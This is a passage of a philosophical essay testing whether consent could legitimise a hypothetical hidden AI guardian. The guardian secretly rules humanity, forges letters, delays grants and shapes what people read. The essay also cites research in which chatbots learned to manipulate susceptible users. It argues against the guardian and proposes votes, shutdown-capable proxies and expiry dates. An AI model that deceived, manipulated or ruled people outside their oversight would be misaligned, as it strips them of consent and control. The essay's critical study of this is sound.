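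Hypothetical consent does have a place in the decision. A patient who would have had the operation anyway can't win damages, because the doctor's silence made no difference to what happened to him. The guardian might appeal to this rule, but it determines only whether the doctor owes damages. The doctor still failed in his duty, and the judges were willing to call such a failure "unpardonable" even when it had no legal consequence. They also had little trust in a patient's testimony that he would have refused, because he is guessing after he has been injured. They preferred to ask what a prudent person in his position would have decided.

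### The women who would have asked for caesareans

Britain's leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery, but McLellan didn't mention the risk. She routinely kept it from diabetic patients because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The birth went wrong, and Montgomery's son has cerebral palsy.

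The judges kept an exception for information that would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but held that McLellan's reason fell far short of it. She could explain why she preferred a vaginal delivery, but Montgomery was entitled to disagree. A lower court had found that Montgomery would have gone ahead with the vaginal delivery even if she had known of the risk. The Supreme Court reversed this, largely because McLellan herself said she was sure Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean. Likewise, if a guardian hides because it expects people to say no, that expectation is the best evidence against premise 1.

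The judges also criticized an older approach in which a doctor's duty to mention a risk could depend on whether the patient asked. They pointed out that a patient may not know there is anything to ask about, and that the people who know least need the information most. So the guardian can't defend itself by saying that nobody asked whether a hidden AI was running the world.

Professional guidance is now at least as strict. Under *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council's guidance for British doctors, "serious harm" has to mean more than that a patient might get upset, refuse treatment or choose a different one. A doctor considering withholding information should take legal advice. She may delay bad news, but she should tell the patient that there is more to discuss, and she should record when she can share it. The American Medical Association's *Withholding Information from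 Patients* (2022) goes further. It treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable except in an emergency when the patient can't decide for herself, and it says doctors should tell her once the emergency is over. Otherwise, doctors may pace what they disclose, but they need a definite plan so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

### Whether to abolish the privilege

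Some lawyers would abolish therapeutic privilege. Finnerty (2021), in *The Privilege of Information*, doubts that any doctor has ever used it successfully as a defence in England, Wales or Ireland, and considers it especially dangerous in childbirth. Cave (2017), in *The ill-informed*, argues that it is so vague that it is unfair to both doctors and patients, because nobody has explained what counts as serious harm. Other professions do without it. A barrister, for example, can't hide from a client that she may lose her case, even if the news would cause a breakdown.

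Cave mainly argues that patients don't need the privilege for their protection. Doctors can already treat people in an emergency, choose their words carefully and respect a patient's wish not to know. If a mental impairment prevents a patient from weighing some piece of information, the law on incapacity already lets doctors act in her best interests.

Others want to keep a narrow version of therapeutic privilege. *The Need to Know* defends one, arguing that doctors now have to tell patients whatever a reasonable person would want to hear, and that this could be disastrous for a few patients. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* proposes writing the privilege into Chinese law, but would never let a doctor use it to conceal a diagnosis completely from a patient who asked.

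The Australian case *Battersby v Tottman* is the hardest to fit under a clear rule. A doctor didn't warn a woman with psychosis that her drug could damage her eyesight. If he had, she would probably have stopped taking it and been at serious risk of suicide. The court accepted his defence, although the harm he feared would have come from her refusing the drug. Cave thinks an English court could reach the same result by finding that she was unable to weigh that risk. I find this more convincing than extending therapeutic privilege, because it at least requires someone to examine the woman's state of mind.

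Even the narrow version of the privilege gives the guardian little support. It covers only harm that the truth would do to the person who hears it, so it doesn't apply if the guardian hides to keep weapon builders from changing their methods, which protects other people. A guardian that hides to spare people despair at not ruling themselves has a stronger case. But it would have to show, person by person, that the news would make them seriously ill, since distress isn't enough. Cave describes an English case in which hospitals had kept tissue from dead children without their parents' consent. The hospitals argued that telling the parents would have caused needless distress and perhaps psychiatric harm. The judge rejected this because nobody seemed to have considered the parents case by case. The guardian applies one policy to 8 billion people, most of whom would surely cope with the news.

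A few philosophers are more tolerant of medical lies. According to *An "ethics of strangers"?*, Gerald Dworkin thinks that lying even to a patient with full capacity can sometimes be justified. One proposed example is lying to spare her a harsh truth that could make no positive difference to her. But the truth could benefit the guardian's subjects. For example, they could set limits on the guardian or stop blaming themselves for a lost grant.

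| | Emergency research | Therapeutic privilege | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The patient is too ill to consent | The patient can usually decide, but the truth would harm her | People can decide but don't know there is a decision |
| Urgency | Treatment can't wait for a representative | Not required | Real during a plot, absent between plots |
| Duration | Hours, in most cases | Until she can safely hear the truth | Indefinite |
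| Who reviews | A review board, an outside doctor and a data committee | A court, if the patient sues | The guardian |
| Who is told | The community beforehand, then the patient or family | Perhaps a relative or colleagues | Nobody |
| When it ends | When the study ends, or the patient or family withdraws | When the danger of telling her passes | When the guardian chooses |

### Whether humanity is incapable of deciding

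The guardian may answer that the first row of the table is wrong. People can decide many things, but perhaps they can no more judge a superintelligence than a toddler can judge a vaccination. Parents vaccinate a toddler without asking his permission, and they don't always tell him the truth about the needle.

This argument has some respectable support. Estlund, who opposes rule by experts, allows that a "competence gap" can justify paternalism in special cases, such as children. *Epistocratic Paternalism* applies the comparison to politics, suggesting that taking charge of someone is plausibly justified if their competence is low enough and the person taking charge would do enough better. The gap between the guardian and an adult may be far wider than that between an adult and a toddler. Rost's worry about rulers whose minds are not comparable to ours also suggests such a gap.

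Doctors and courts, however, assess whether a person can make the decision herself, not how she compares with others. Under England's Mental Capacity Act of 2005, which Cave sets out, they assume that an adult can decide unless an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from understanding the relevant information, remembering it, weighing it or communicating a decision. Spence knew far more about spines than Canterbury did, and the judges treated this as a reason to inform Canterbury, who had nobody else to learn from. If being less able than someone else were enough to make a person incapable of deciding, the guardian would itself lose the right to decide as soon as somebody built a better AI.

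Capacity also depends on the decision being made. Cave describes a woman with bipolar disorder who wanted an abortion at 24 weeks. Paranoid thoughts prevented her from weighing how much support her husband and mother would give her, but a judge found that she understood enough of the rest to decide. Similarly, people may be unable to work out which rival AI is dangerous but still able to decide whether they want a protector that forges their colleagues' letters, a question they could understand in a few minutes. The official guidance on the Act warns against assessing someone's understanding before she has been given the relevant information, and the guardian hasn't given its subjects any of that information.

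Children and incapable adults also keep protections that the guardian's subjects lack. A toddler can see who is in charge of him, other adults can step in if his parents are cruel, and he will grow up. An incapable patient still takes part in the decision as fully as she can, and her family can take a dispute to court. The guardian would both diagnose humanity's incapacity and appoint itself to act on the diagnosis.

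If the guardian is right that people can't understand enough to judge it, that damages its own argument. Doctors can ask what an unconscious man would have wanted because he had opinions before he passed out. If a patient has never been able to form a view on the matter, they can only do what is best for her. By the guardian's own account, humanity has never been able to judge a superintelligence, so there is no earlier opinion to consult. The guardian could imagine people clever enough to judge it, but then Sobel's worry about advisers so far above ordinary people applies. Otherwise, the guardian must go back to justifying its rule by its results.

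## Approval given after the fact

An emergency patient who recovers can tell the doctors what he thinks of being treated without consent. The guardian could give its subjects a similar chance. Once the world was safe, it would reveal itself, explain the two pandemics and the forged letters, and expect people to thank it. Their thanks would be actual approval, whereas the guardian has so far only predicted what they would say.

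### Consent that comes late

Gerald Dworkin described parents' control of their children as a wager that the children will later see that the control was wise. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed this idea into a general theory. She based the justification of paternalism on a person's actual consent, but allowed the consent to come after the interference. According to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Carter's definition of such consent covers both someone who explicitly agrees afterwards and someone who is merely disposed to agree if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

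The second part of this definition would suit the guardian well, because people could be disposed to agree without ever hearing about it. But a disposition to agree if told some fact is hypothetical consent, so Enoch's objections apply again. Later approval adds something only if the guardian reveals itself and lets people answer.

Van De Veer objected that people can be glad about something that wronged them. Suppose a gang knocks you out, you miss your flight, and the plane explodes. You are delighted to have missed it, but you never consented to the attack and may still want compensation.

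Most philosophers had given up on subsequent consent by the time Chwang defended it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). He argues that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense that you give up your right to complain or demand compensation, and that this is different from being glad it happened. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. You can also consent to something without being glad of it. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he didn't mind and said so.

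On this account, people who are glad to have escaped two pandemics haven't yet consented to the guardian's rule. To do so, they would also have to give up their complaint about the letters.

### Whether psychiatric patients say thank you

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone offered what he called the "thank you" theory of committing people to hospital against their will, which holds that patients who refuse treatment will be grateful for it once they are better. The editorial *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment* remarks that nothing reassures a psychiatrist who uses this power as much as a grateful patient.

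Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, reinterviewed 60 patients when they left a state hospital. Nearly two-thirds of them were involuntary patients who had doubted at first that the hospital would help. Only 15 of these had changed their minds, and even that share may be too high, because patients who did well were more likely to get a second interview.

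A larger study is, at first sight, more encouraging for Stone. For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and reinterviewed 62% about a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 said at the second interview that they had needed it. Of 198 who had said they did need it, only 9 now disagreed.

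But these patients reported as much coercion in the second interview as in the first, and they felt no better about their admission. Patients who had felt coerced were less likely to decide that they had needed hospital (20 of 45) than those who hadn't (13 of 18). Of the involuntary patients who had first denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it. Gardner and colleagues saw little sign of gratitude, and conclude that "thank you" may be the wrong name for the theory.

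Patients who had felt deceived during their admission were not significantly less likely to change their minds about needing it, which favors the guardian. But Gardner and colleagues had so few patients that they could have missed a real difference. A patient deceived on the way into hospital also soon finds out where she is, while people ruled by a hidden guardian may never find out about it.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom they quote, thinks later approval can show that doctors were right not to give too much weight to a refusal, but he doesn't think it cancels the refusal. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. A patient can reasonably say both that she needed treatment and that the staff treated her badly.

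### Patients who woke up in a trial

Patients in emergency trials hadn't refused anything, so they are closer to the guardian's subjects. The cardiologist Neal Dickert has worked with several teams that afterwards asked such patients, or relatives answering for them, what they thought.

Scicluna, Biros and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research*, surveyed 317 people after a trial of three drugs for seizures that would not stop. When asked if they were glad about being included, 10% disagreed, but 27% disagreed with enrolling people without consent. So at least one in six objected to enrollment without consent without saying they were unhappy about being included. Black participants objected more often than white participants (36% against 23%). A guardian that looked only at the first question would have missed most of the people who objected.

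People's answers also depend on how things turned out for them. In *Impact of individual clinical outcomes on trial participants' perspectives on enrollment* (2017), Whitesides, Baren and colleagues matched interviews with the medical records of 74 patients from a brain injury trial. The doctors had the same reason for not asking whatever the outcome, but 89% of interviewees accepted the enrolment without consent when the patient had recovered well for someone with that injury, compared with 59% when the patient had recovered badly.

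In *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, a survey about plasma in air ambulances, respondents changed their answers during a single phone call. At first, 88% accepted that the researchers had enrolled them or their relative without consent. This rose to 95% after the interviewer told them that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when she asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. Even 80% is real support for emergency research. None of the respondents had known about the opt-out bracelets, and 8.6% said they would have wanted one.

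Some people never get the chance to approve or object. A Dutch trial compared ordinary resuscitation with a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. For *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to survivors and relatives, and 26 of the 32 who replied approved of asking for consent later. But 57 of the 88 patients at the hospitals involved had died before the doctors could get anyone's consent, and only eight of those 57 families took part.

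The guardian would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. About 60 million people die each year. If the guardian revealed itself after thirty years, roughly 1.8 billion people would already have died without learning who ruled them.

### Milgram's letter

Milgram's obedience experiment is the best-known case in which people were deceived and later asked for their opinion. The volunteers believed they were giving painful shocks to a stranger, yet according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 84% said afterwards that they were glad to have taken part, and only about 1% regretted it. These figures seem to strongly support the view that people would approve of a hidden guardian's rule once they learned of it.

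However, Milgram mailed his questionnaire with a report that gave the volunteers reasons to be glad. According to the American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, the report explained why the deception was necessary and told them that they had helped the first scientific efforts to understand obedience. Griggs (2016), in *Milgram's Obedience Study*, adds that roughly 600 of them had waited about a year to learn that the shocks were fake. So many of them learned that they hadn't hurt anyone, and that they had served science, at about the time Milgram asked how they felt.

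In *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and colleagues studied the replies in Yale's archive. They think the volunteers were happy because the experimenter had convinced them that they were contributing to progress. They consider this a more serious ethical problem than the stress, because it made harming someone seem worthwhile.

Interviews recorded straight after the sessions give a different impression. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of these interviews. Of the 46 volunteers who had continued to the highest shock, fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, while 72% said they hadn't thought the other man was really being harmed. This is a good reason to distrust thanks given in reply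 to the deceiver's own account of what he did, though it doesn't prove that Milgram's report created the volunteers' later pride.

Someone could also tick "very glad" on the questionnaire and still think that Milgram should have told her the truth a year earlier.

### An experiment on r/changemyview

A more recent case more closely resembles the guardian's letters. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling anyone. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. They received 137 "deltas", symbols that the original poster gives to comments that changed or seriously challenged her view.

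Some of the accounts posed as particular kinds of people. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* mentions a male rape victim who played down his trauma, a domestic violence counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another bot searched users' profiles so that the replies could suit each reader.

The researchers told the moderators afterwards, as they had planned, and the moderators told everyone else in April 2025. The researchers defended the project by saying that their university had approved it and that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. They wanted to learn how dangerous persuasive AI might be and, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, believed that "the benefits outweigh the risks".

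Hardly anyone thanked the researchers who secretly experimented on a Reddit forum's users with AI-generated comments. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, and the forum's community rejected the researchers' defence. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' complaint that people don't come to the forum "to be experimented upon". The moderators also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed.

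Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university at first stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

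The deltas show that some users valued the comments when they read them. But those users thought they were replying to a person, perhaps one with painful experience of the subject. The users who later objected were angry that a bot had written the comments and that nobody had asked for their consent. Their anger doesn't show that the arguments were bad, and some users may still hold the views that a bot persuaded them to adopt.

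The guardian can argue that it would offer people far more than a research paper. They might forgive a forged letter that saved their lives, even if they resented a forged comment about politics. That is plausible, but the Zurich team also expected the forum's members to give the study's good purpose more weight than they did.

### Acting on the expectation of thanks

When the guardian delays a grant, it can't know whether the researcher will approve in thirty years. She might die first, or the guardian's plan might fail and give her no reason to approve. Van De Veer thought it very odd for the rightness of an act to depend on such luck.

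Chwang replies that consent given beforehand involves luck too. A surgeon may operate because someone has forged a patient's signature. If we judge her by what she reasonably believed, she did nothing wrong, and we should say the same of someone who reasonably expects later consent. If we judge by the facts, both can be unlucky. Chwang compares later consent to a loan, which a bank makes today because of what the borrower will do in the future.

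Expecting your later approval is a good justification for the stranger who pulls you off Mill's bridge, because he has every reason to think you won't mind and will find out within minutes. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if you condemn the rescue afterwards, that doesn't make it wrong, provided he didn't know you would object, but it does make any further interference wrong. The hidden guardian never gives people the chance to condemn its first rescue, so it can keep rescuing them without learning whether they minded.

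A guardian that intends to hide for ever can't use Chwang's answer, because it can't reasonably expect consent that it knows will never come. Lightning might prevent the person on the bridge from ever consenting, but this guardian prevents consent deliberately by staying hidden.

People also change their minds more than once. Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic of subsequent consent, asked how we should judge an act that someone first resents, then welcomes, then regrets. Chwang admits that he has no general solution, but says that the same puzzle arises when people waver before the act. The guardian would choose when to reveal itself, so it could pick the year when people were most likely to be pleased.

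### Approval that the ruler has produced

The most serious objection to later consent is that the interference itself can produce the consent. A mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of what he did to them. Chwang agrees that this approval is worthless, and if people had an opinion beforehand, he would count that one instead. But children raised in a cult had no earlier opinion, and neither did children raised normally, who often come to appreciate their parents' rules because of values their parents taught them. Chwang says we have to look at how the approval came about, and in particular whether the process bypassed the person's own reasoning, but he leaves the details open.

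The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams dealt with the political version of this problem in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published in 2005, after his death. He thought a state must be able to justify its power to each person it rules. Under what he called the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of that justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced it. Williams had coercive power in mind, and the guardian rarely coerces anyone openly. But the principle would be pointless if a ruler could escape it by using forged letters instead of threats.

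Williams realized that it is hard to say when power has produced a belief in the relevant sense. Every government runs schools, and most of those schools teach children to think well of the government. Elsewhere he suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Someone who learns that her school taught her to respect the courts can go and watch a trial, and may respect them just as much afterwards. Suppose instead she learns that the guardian spent twenty years showing her stories about kind, invisible protectors and hiding reports of AI systems that went wrong. She would still believe pandemics are terrible, but would have good reason to doubt her warm feelings towards the guardian.

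The guardian might predict that people's approval would survive this test too. But that would be another prediction of what people would say, and this time the guardian would be judging the effects of its own influence.

An AI system that aims at people's approval can get it by changing what they want instead of doing what they want, and it needn't be scheming to do so. In 2024 the computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues showed mathematically that common ways of training AI assume fixed preferences, and can therefore reward a system for changing them. They compared eight definitions of good behaviour that allow for change, such as judging the system by what people wanted at the start or by what they want at the end. Each definition either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. In experiments the same year, Carroll and other colleagues trained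 chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people would approve of the guardian if it had not influenced what they read, and 90% would approve if it had spent ten years influencing their reading to prepare them. If later approval makes a ruler legitimate, this preparation makes the guardian more legitimate. This is Simmons's objection about indoctrination again, and Williams's principle explains why the reasoning fails.

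Researchers also couldn't easily tell how much of people's approval came from the guardian's influence, because a guardian that protects the whole world leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The patients studied by Gardner and colleagues had at least formed their opinions of hospital before they arrived, and half of the 64 who objected kept those opinions.

The guardian could make people's later approval more credible. It could avoid influencing what they read about AI and government, hand its records to investigators it didn't choose, and allow a few years of open argument before asking whether they approved. If most people then said they didn't mind, they would have given up their complaint about the past, and those who still minded could say so. The woman who forgave the forged letters could also ask the guardian not to send any more.

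## Consent given in advance to an unnamed protector

The woman who forgave the forged letters might have refused them if asked beforehand. Suppose that, before any guardian exists, the world votes on whether an AI may protect it in secret. Voters don't learn which AI it will be, exactly what it will do or when it will start, but they know they are authorizing one. Those who vote yes have expressly consented, so Ronald Dworkin's objection that hypothetical contracts aren't binding doesn't apply to them.

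Patients and research volunteers already make agreements of this kind, and some of them work well.

### Patients who bind themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release, then blocks their ears with wax. Psychiatric patients can make a similar arrangement, called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. Someone with bipolar disorder may agree, while she is well, that doctors should take her to hospital when she next becomes manic, even if she refuses at the time. A Ulysses contract is a kind of advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes about treatment in case they later can't decide for themselves.

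In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) describe how these directives work in the Netherlands, which has a specific law on them. The patient writes the directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent doctor checks that she is capable of deciding. The directive must state when doctors should treat her against her will, what treatment they should give, how long it may last and when they must stop.

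Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list, and 719 of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder (77%) favoured such directives. The true share may be lower, since few people on the list replied and the question began by saying that some people think the directives are a good idea. Of the 463 supporters whose explanations the researchers analysed, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. People voting for a guardian don't expect to lose their ability to think, so they would need a different reason to bind themselves, such as that anything the public is told also reaches people building weapons.

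These patients also know when doctors are treating them. *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* (Singh 2008) comes closer to the guardian's case. Singh, a psychiatrist, defends secretly medicating patients as a rare last resort and drafts a directive consenting to it himself. If he becomes psychotic, refuses treatment and is a danger to himself or others, the directive allows his carers to treat him covertly until he understands his illness well enough to consent. A person he has named would decide after consulting his psychiatrist and, if necessary, a second one.

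Someone can knowingly consent to concealed help, as Singh does. He doesn't know when the treatment might begin or which drug he would get, but he knows what would trigger it, who would decide and when it would end. People who simply authorized "a protector" would know none of this.

Latha (2010), in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, warns that patients treated covertly may conclude that they got better on their own or were never ill. Similarly, if a guardian prevented every pandemic and nobody told people, they could reasonably conclude that they had never needed it.

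### Agreeing to research that nobody has planned

Biobanks store blood, tissue and data for studies that scientists may not think of for years. Donors can't agree to each study in advance, so they may give broad consent, which covers a category of research, or blanket consent, which covers all of it. Biobanks could also ask donors about every study, but Ploug and Holm (2017) worry in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* that people would start to agree or refuse out of habit.

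Ploug and Holm propose meta-consent, in which people choose how researchers should ask for their consent in future. For each type of data or research, a person can require a request every time, give broad or blanket consent, or refuse altogether. People can change their choices whenever they like and get regular reminders to reconsider them. They invited 1,000 Danish adults to make these choices on a phone or tablet about who could use their health data, and 221 did so.

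| Type of research | Never | Ask every time | Broad consent | Blanket consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private, non-commercial | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Private, commercial | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

With so few replies, the percentages may not hold for Danes in general, but the same people were nearly three times as likely to give blanket consent to public researchers as to commercial ones. If people care this much about who reads their medical records, they will surely care who protects them in secret. A ballot could leave the AI unnamed but show whether a company, a government or an international body would run it.

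### A relative who knows the secret

Some experiments can't work if the participants know their purpose. The philosopher Soble (1978), in *Deception in Social Science Research*, pointed out that telling researchers to find an honest method doesn't help in these cases. Patry (2001), in *Informed Consent and Deception in Psychological Research*, describes Soble's proposed solution. Volunteers join a pool for a fixed period, such as a year, agree to take part in a certain number of experiments, and say whether they accept deception. Before a deceptive experiment, the researchers explain everything to a volunteer's relative, who can refuse on the volunteer's behalf.

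With authorized deception in a single study, the participant gets a warning, but nobody who knows her learns the secret. Soble's proposal adds a proxy, someone who knows her and is told the secret. Proxies aren't perfectly reliable, though. Patry cites a study in which 31% of them agreed to an experiment even though they thought their relative would have refused. He would let participants choose their own proxies and would still warn them that they might receive false information.

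Patry also objects to Soble's proposal to make everyone in the pool a candidate for deceptive experiments without telling them. Soble wanted to avoid deceiving only the kind of people who don't mind it, but volunteers who had declined to be deceived would naturally assume that they were safe.

In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke imagines that researchers tell the whole truth about their study to his trusted Aunt Mabel, who then advises him whether to take part. He decides for himself, relying on her advice as a shopper relies on the regulator when buying an unfamiliar food. Clarke calls this indirect consent. He thinks that if Aunt Mabel decided for him, it wouldn't be his consent, however well she knew his preferences.

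### A ballot for the guardian

One proposal based on these models would have all adults vote, before anyone switches on a guardian, on whether a publicly run AI may secretly prevent engineered pandemics for the next five years. The AI would be allowed to delay grants and block dangerous AI systems, but not to forge letters or influence what people read about AI or government. Voters would elect 100 proxies, who would see everything the guardian does and could stop any action or shut the guardian down. Six months before the five years are up, the proxies would have to publish a full account, apart from details of plots still in progress. The permission would lapse at the end of the five years unless people voted to renew it.

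| Part of the proposal | Defect it is meant to cure |
|---|---|
| Public vote | Nobody has consented, and nobody knows there is anything to object to |
| Stated limits | Permission to do "whatever keeps order" would cover almost anything |
| Informed proxies | The guardian judges its own conduct, and nobody can check its predictions |
| Expiry date | Its emergency powers continue after the emergency |
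| Compulsory disclosure | People can't judge its record, complain or correct false beliefs about their own lives |

Voters can consent by ballot without learning whether a guardian will start work. Um suggests seeking consent to a deception either by naming its subject, as poker players do, or by giving people alternatives. For example, researchers can tell participants that a pill is either a drug or a sugar pill, so that they can consider both possibilities without knowing which is true. Voters could likewise agree that for the next five years an AI may or may not be protecting them.

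The vote would still turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because everyone would know roughly what might be hidden from them. Some weapon builders would take more care as a result. That is a real drawback, but they wouldn't learn which laboratories the guardian watched or how. A vote would do more to undermine a guardian meant to preserve people's feeling of control, although people who had set its limits would have some actual control.

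The safeguards could also be too slow. Scholten and colleagues report that getting legal permission to treat a Dutch patient under her own directive can take over four weeks, and her crisis may be over by then. If a release were imminent, the guardian would have to act at once and report to the proxies within a day.

Requiring several proxies to agree should reduce mistakes. Suppose each proxy has a 31% chance of approving something the voters would reject. If three proxies judge independently, all three will wrongly approve it only about 3% of the time. Their judgments wouldn't be independent if they all relied on the guardian's reports, so they would need to inspect its records themselves, with help from experts it hadn't chosen. A proxy might also leak the secret, as Tamm did. That possibility would put the guardian's work at risk but give everyone else some protection.

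### How much voters have to know

Critics of blanket consent say it can't be informed, because nobody can describe studies that don't exist yet. Ploug and Holm reply that general information about future research may be all that some people want. Anyone who wants more can choose to be asked for consent to each study.

This reply is convincing for health data but less so for the guardian. The guardian can't ask a scientist for permission each time it wants to delay her grant, so a voter who wants to decide case by case can only vote no. The proxies are a partial substitute, since they know the details and are answerable to the voter. But she shares them with billions of other people, and they can't know her as Aunt Mabel knows her nephew. Clarke himself saw no realistic prospect of getting the public's indirect consent to deception outside the laboratory.

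The ballot therefore has to state whatever would change many people's votes, including who runs the guardian, what it may do to innocent people and whether it may lie to them. It can leave out the guardian's start date and the names of its targets. Singh's directive gives about this much detail, so it would be hard to call his consent uninformed.

### Cancelling something nobody can see

A donor can withdraw from a biobank, but a person who doesn't know whether a guardian is operating can't tell when it is interfering with her. *New VSED Advance Directive* discusses people who ask in advance for carers to withhold food and drink if they develop severe dementia. It argues that a patient who later seems to want a drink hasn't revoked her directive, because she has to understand what she is revoking. By this standard, a researcher who complains to the funding agency about a late grant, unaware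 that the guardian delayed it, hasn't withdrawn her consent to the guardian.

But unlike the patient with dementia, she remembers the vote and understands what it allowed. She can cancel a standing permission without knowing when the guardian has used it, just as someone under meta-consent could withdraw permission to use her health records without knowing which studies had used them. Since the guardian can't exclude one person from its protection against pandemics, people would have to cancel the permission together, for example by a petition that triggers a new vote. To help them decide, the proxies could publish yearly figures on how often the guardian had acted and how often the proxies had stopped it.

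Voters might want to prevent their consent from being cancelled in the middle of an attack. Similarly, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of German views, patients can't revoke such directives in the circumstances they were written for. But if the guardian could declare an emergency itself, it could block any vote against it, so the proxies would have to declare emergencies, each lasting perhaps 30 days at most.

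Ensuring that cancellation works is harder. If people voted to end the scheme and the guardian carried on, they would notice nothing. The proxies could protect them only if they were able to switch the guardian off and confirm that it had stopped.

### People who voted no and people who had no vote

A yes vote expresses only the voter's own consent. If 70% of adults vote for the guardian, then on Simmons's view it gains no legitimacy towards the other 30%, who have expressly refused. Researchers can leave out people who refuse, such as the volunteers in Soble's pool who declined deception, but the guardian would rule the 30% anyway.

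The proposal could spare them some interference, but the guardian's decisions about research and rival AIs would still apply to them. For example, they could join a register that stopped the guardian from reading their private messages, unless the proxies saw good evidence that someone on the register was building a weapon.

Philosophers who base authority on everyone having an equal say would much prefer this vote to an imagined majority, especially since the losers could elect sceptical proxies. But on this view, the guardian's authority over the losers comes from a fair procedure, not from the losers' consent.

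Children and people born later have no say in the first vote. About 130 million babies are born each year, so some 650 million people would be born under the guardian before the first five-year permission expired. Locke denied that a father could consent for his son, and voters can't consent for other people's children either. The expiry date limits the problem, because someone who turned 18 the day after the vote could vote on renewal at about 23. If the permission lasted thirty years, she would be nearly 48.

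### Whether people can bind their later selves

Someone who voted yes may change her mind before the five years are over. Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier decisions using the case of Margo, a remarkably cheerful Alzheimer's patient. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* describes his dispute with the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser over whether to treat Margo for pneumonia if she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment once she no longer recognized her family. Dworkin thinks her earlier decision should govern. Dresser objects to letting it override what Margo wants now.

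Even if Dworkin is right, his argument does little to justify the guardian's rule, because Margo can no longer reconsider her decision and a voter can. Some Ulysses contracts raise the same problem of binding people who can still reconsider. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that supporters of these contracts usually want doctors to enforce them even when the patient is probably still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* instead proposes a directive that doctors may enforce only after finding that the patient can't make the decision. The guardian's subjects remain able to decide, so their earlier vote should bind them only until they repeal it, as with an ordinary law.

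Living under an arrangement can also change what people think of it. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss people who join trials of brain implants and agree beforehand that doctors will remove the device at the end. One woman, Patient R, had her seizure-predicting implant removed against her will and described this as losing a part of herself. Zhao and Lin argue that her original consent could have been valid without settling whether doctors should remove the device years later. They recommend asking people again at regular intervals.

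Their example concerns consent to an ending, so it also counts against switching the guardian off automatically. After five years, public health agencies might have let their own defences decline because no pandemics had come. The proxies should therefore publish their account before the permission expires, so that people can decide whether to renew it or to keep the guardian running for a few months while they rebuild other defences. People would also know by then that the guardian existed, so in a second term it could hide only its methods.

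### A guardian that was there before the vote

All this assumes that nobody has already been steering the voters. Scholten and colleagues found that patients, relatives and professionals worried about undue influence on people writing self-binding directives, and they suggest including a trusted or neutral person. A whole electorate has no such person if a hidden guardian has spent years choosing what everyone reads. The guardian's victory would be a product of its own power, so it would not count under Williams's principle.

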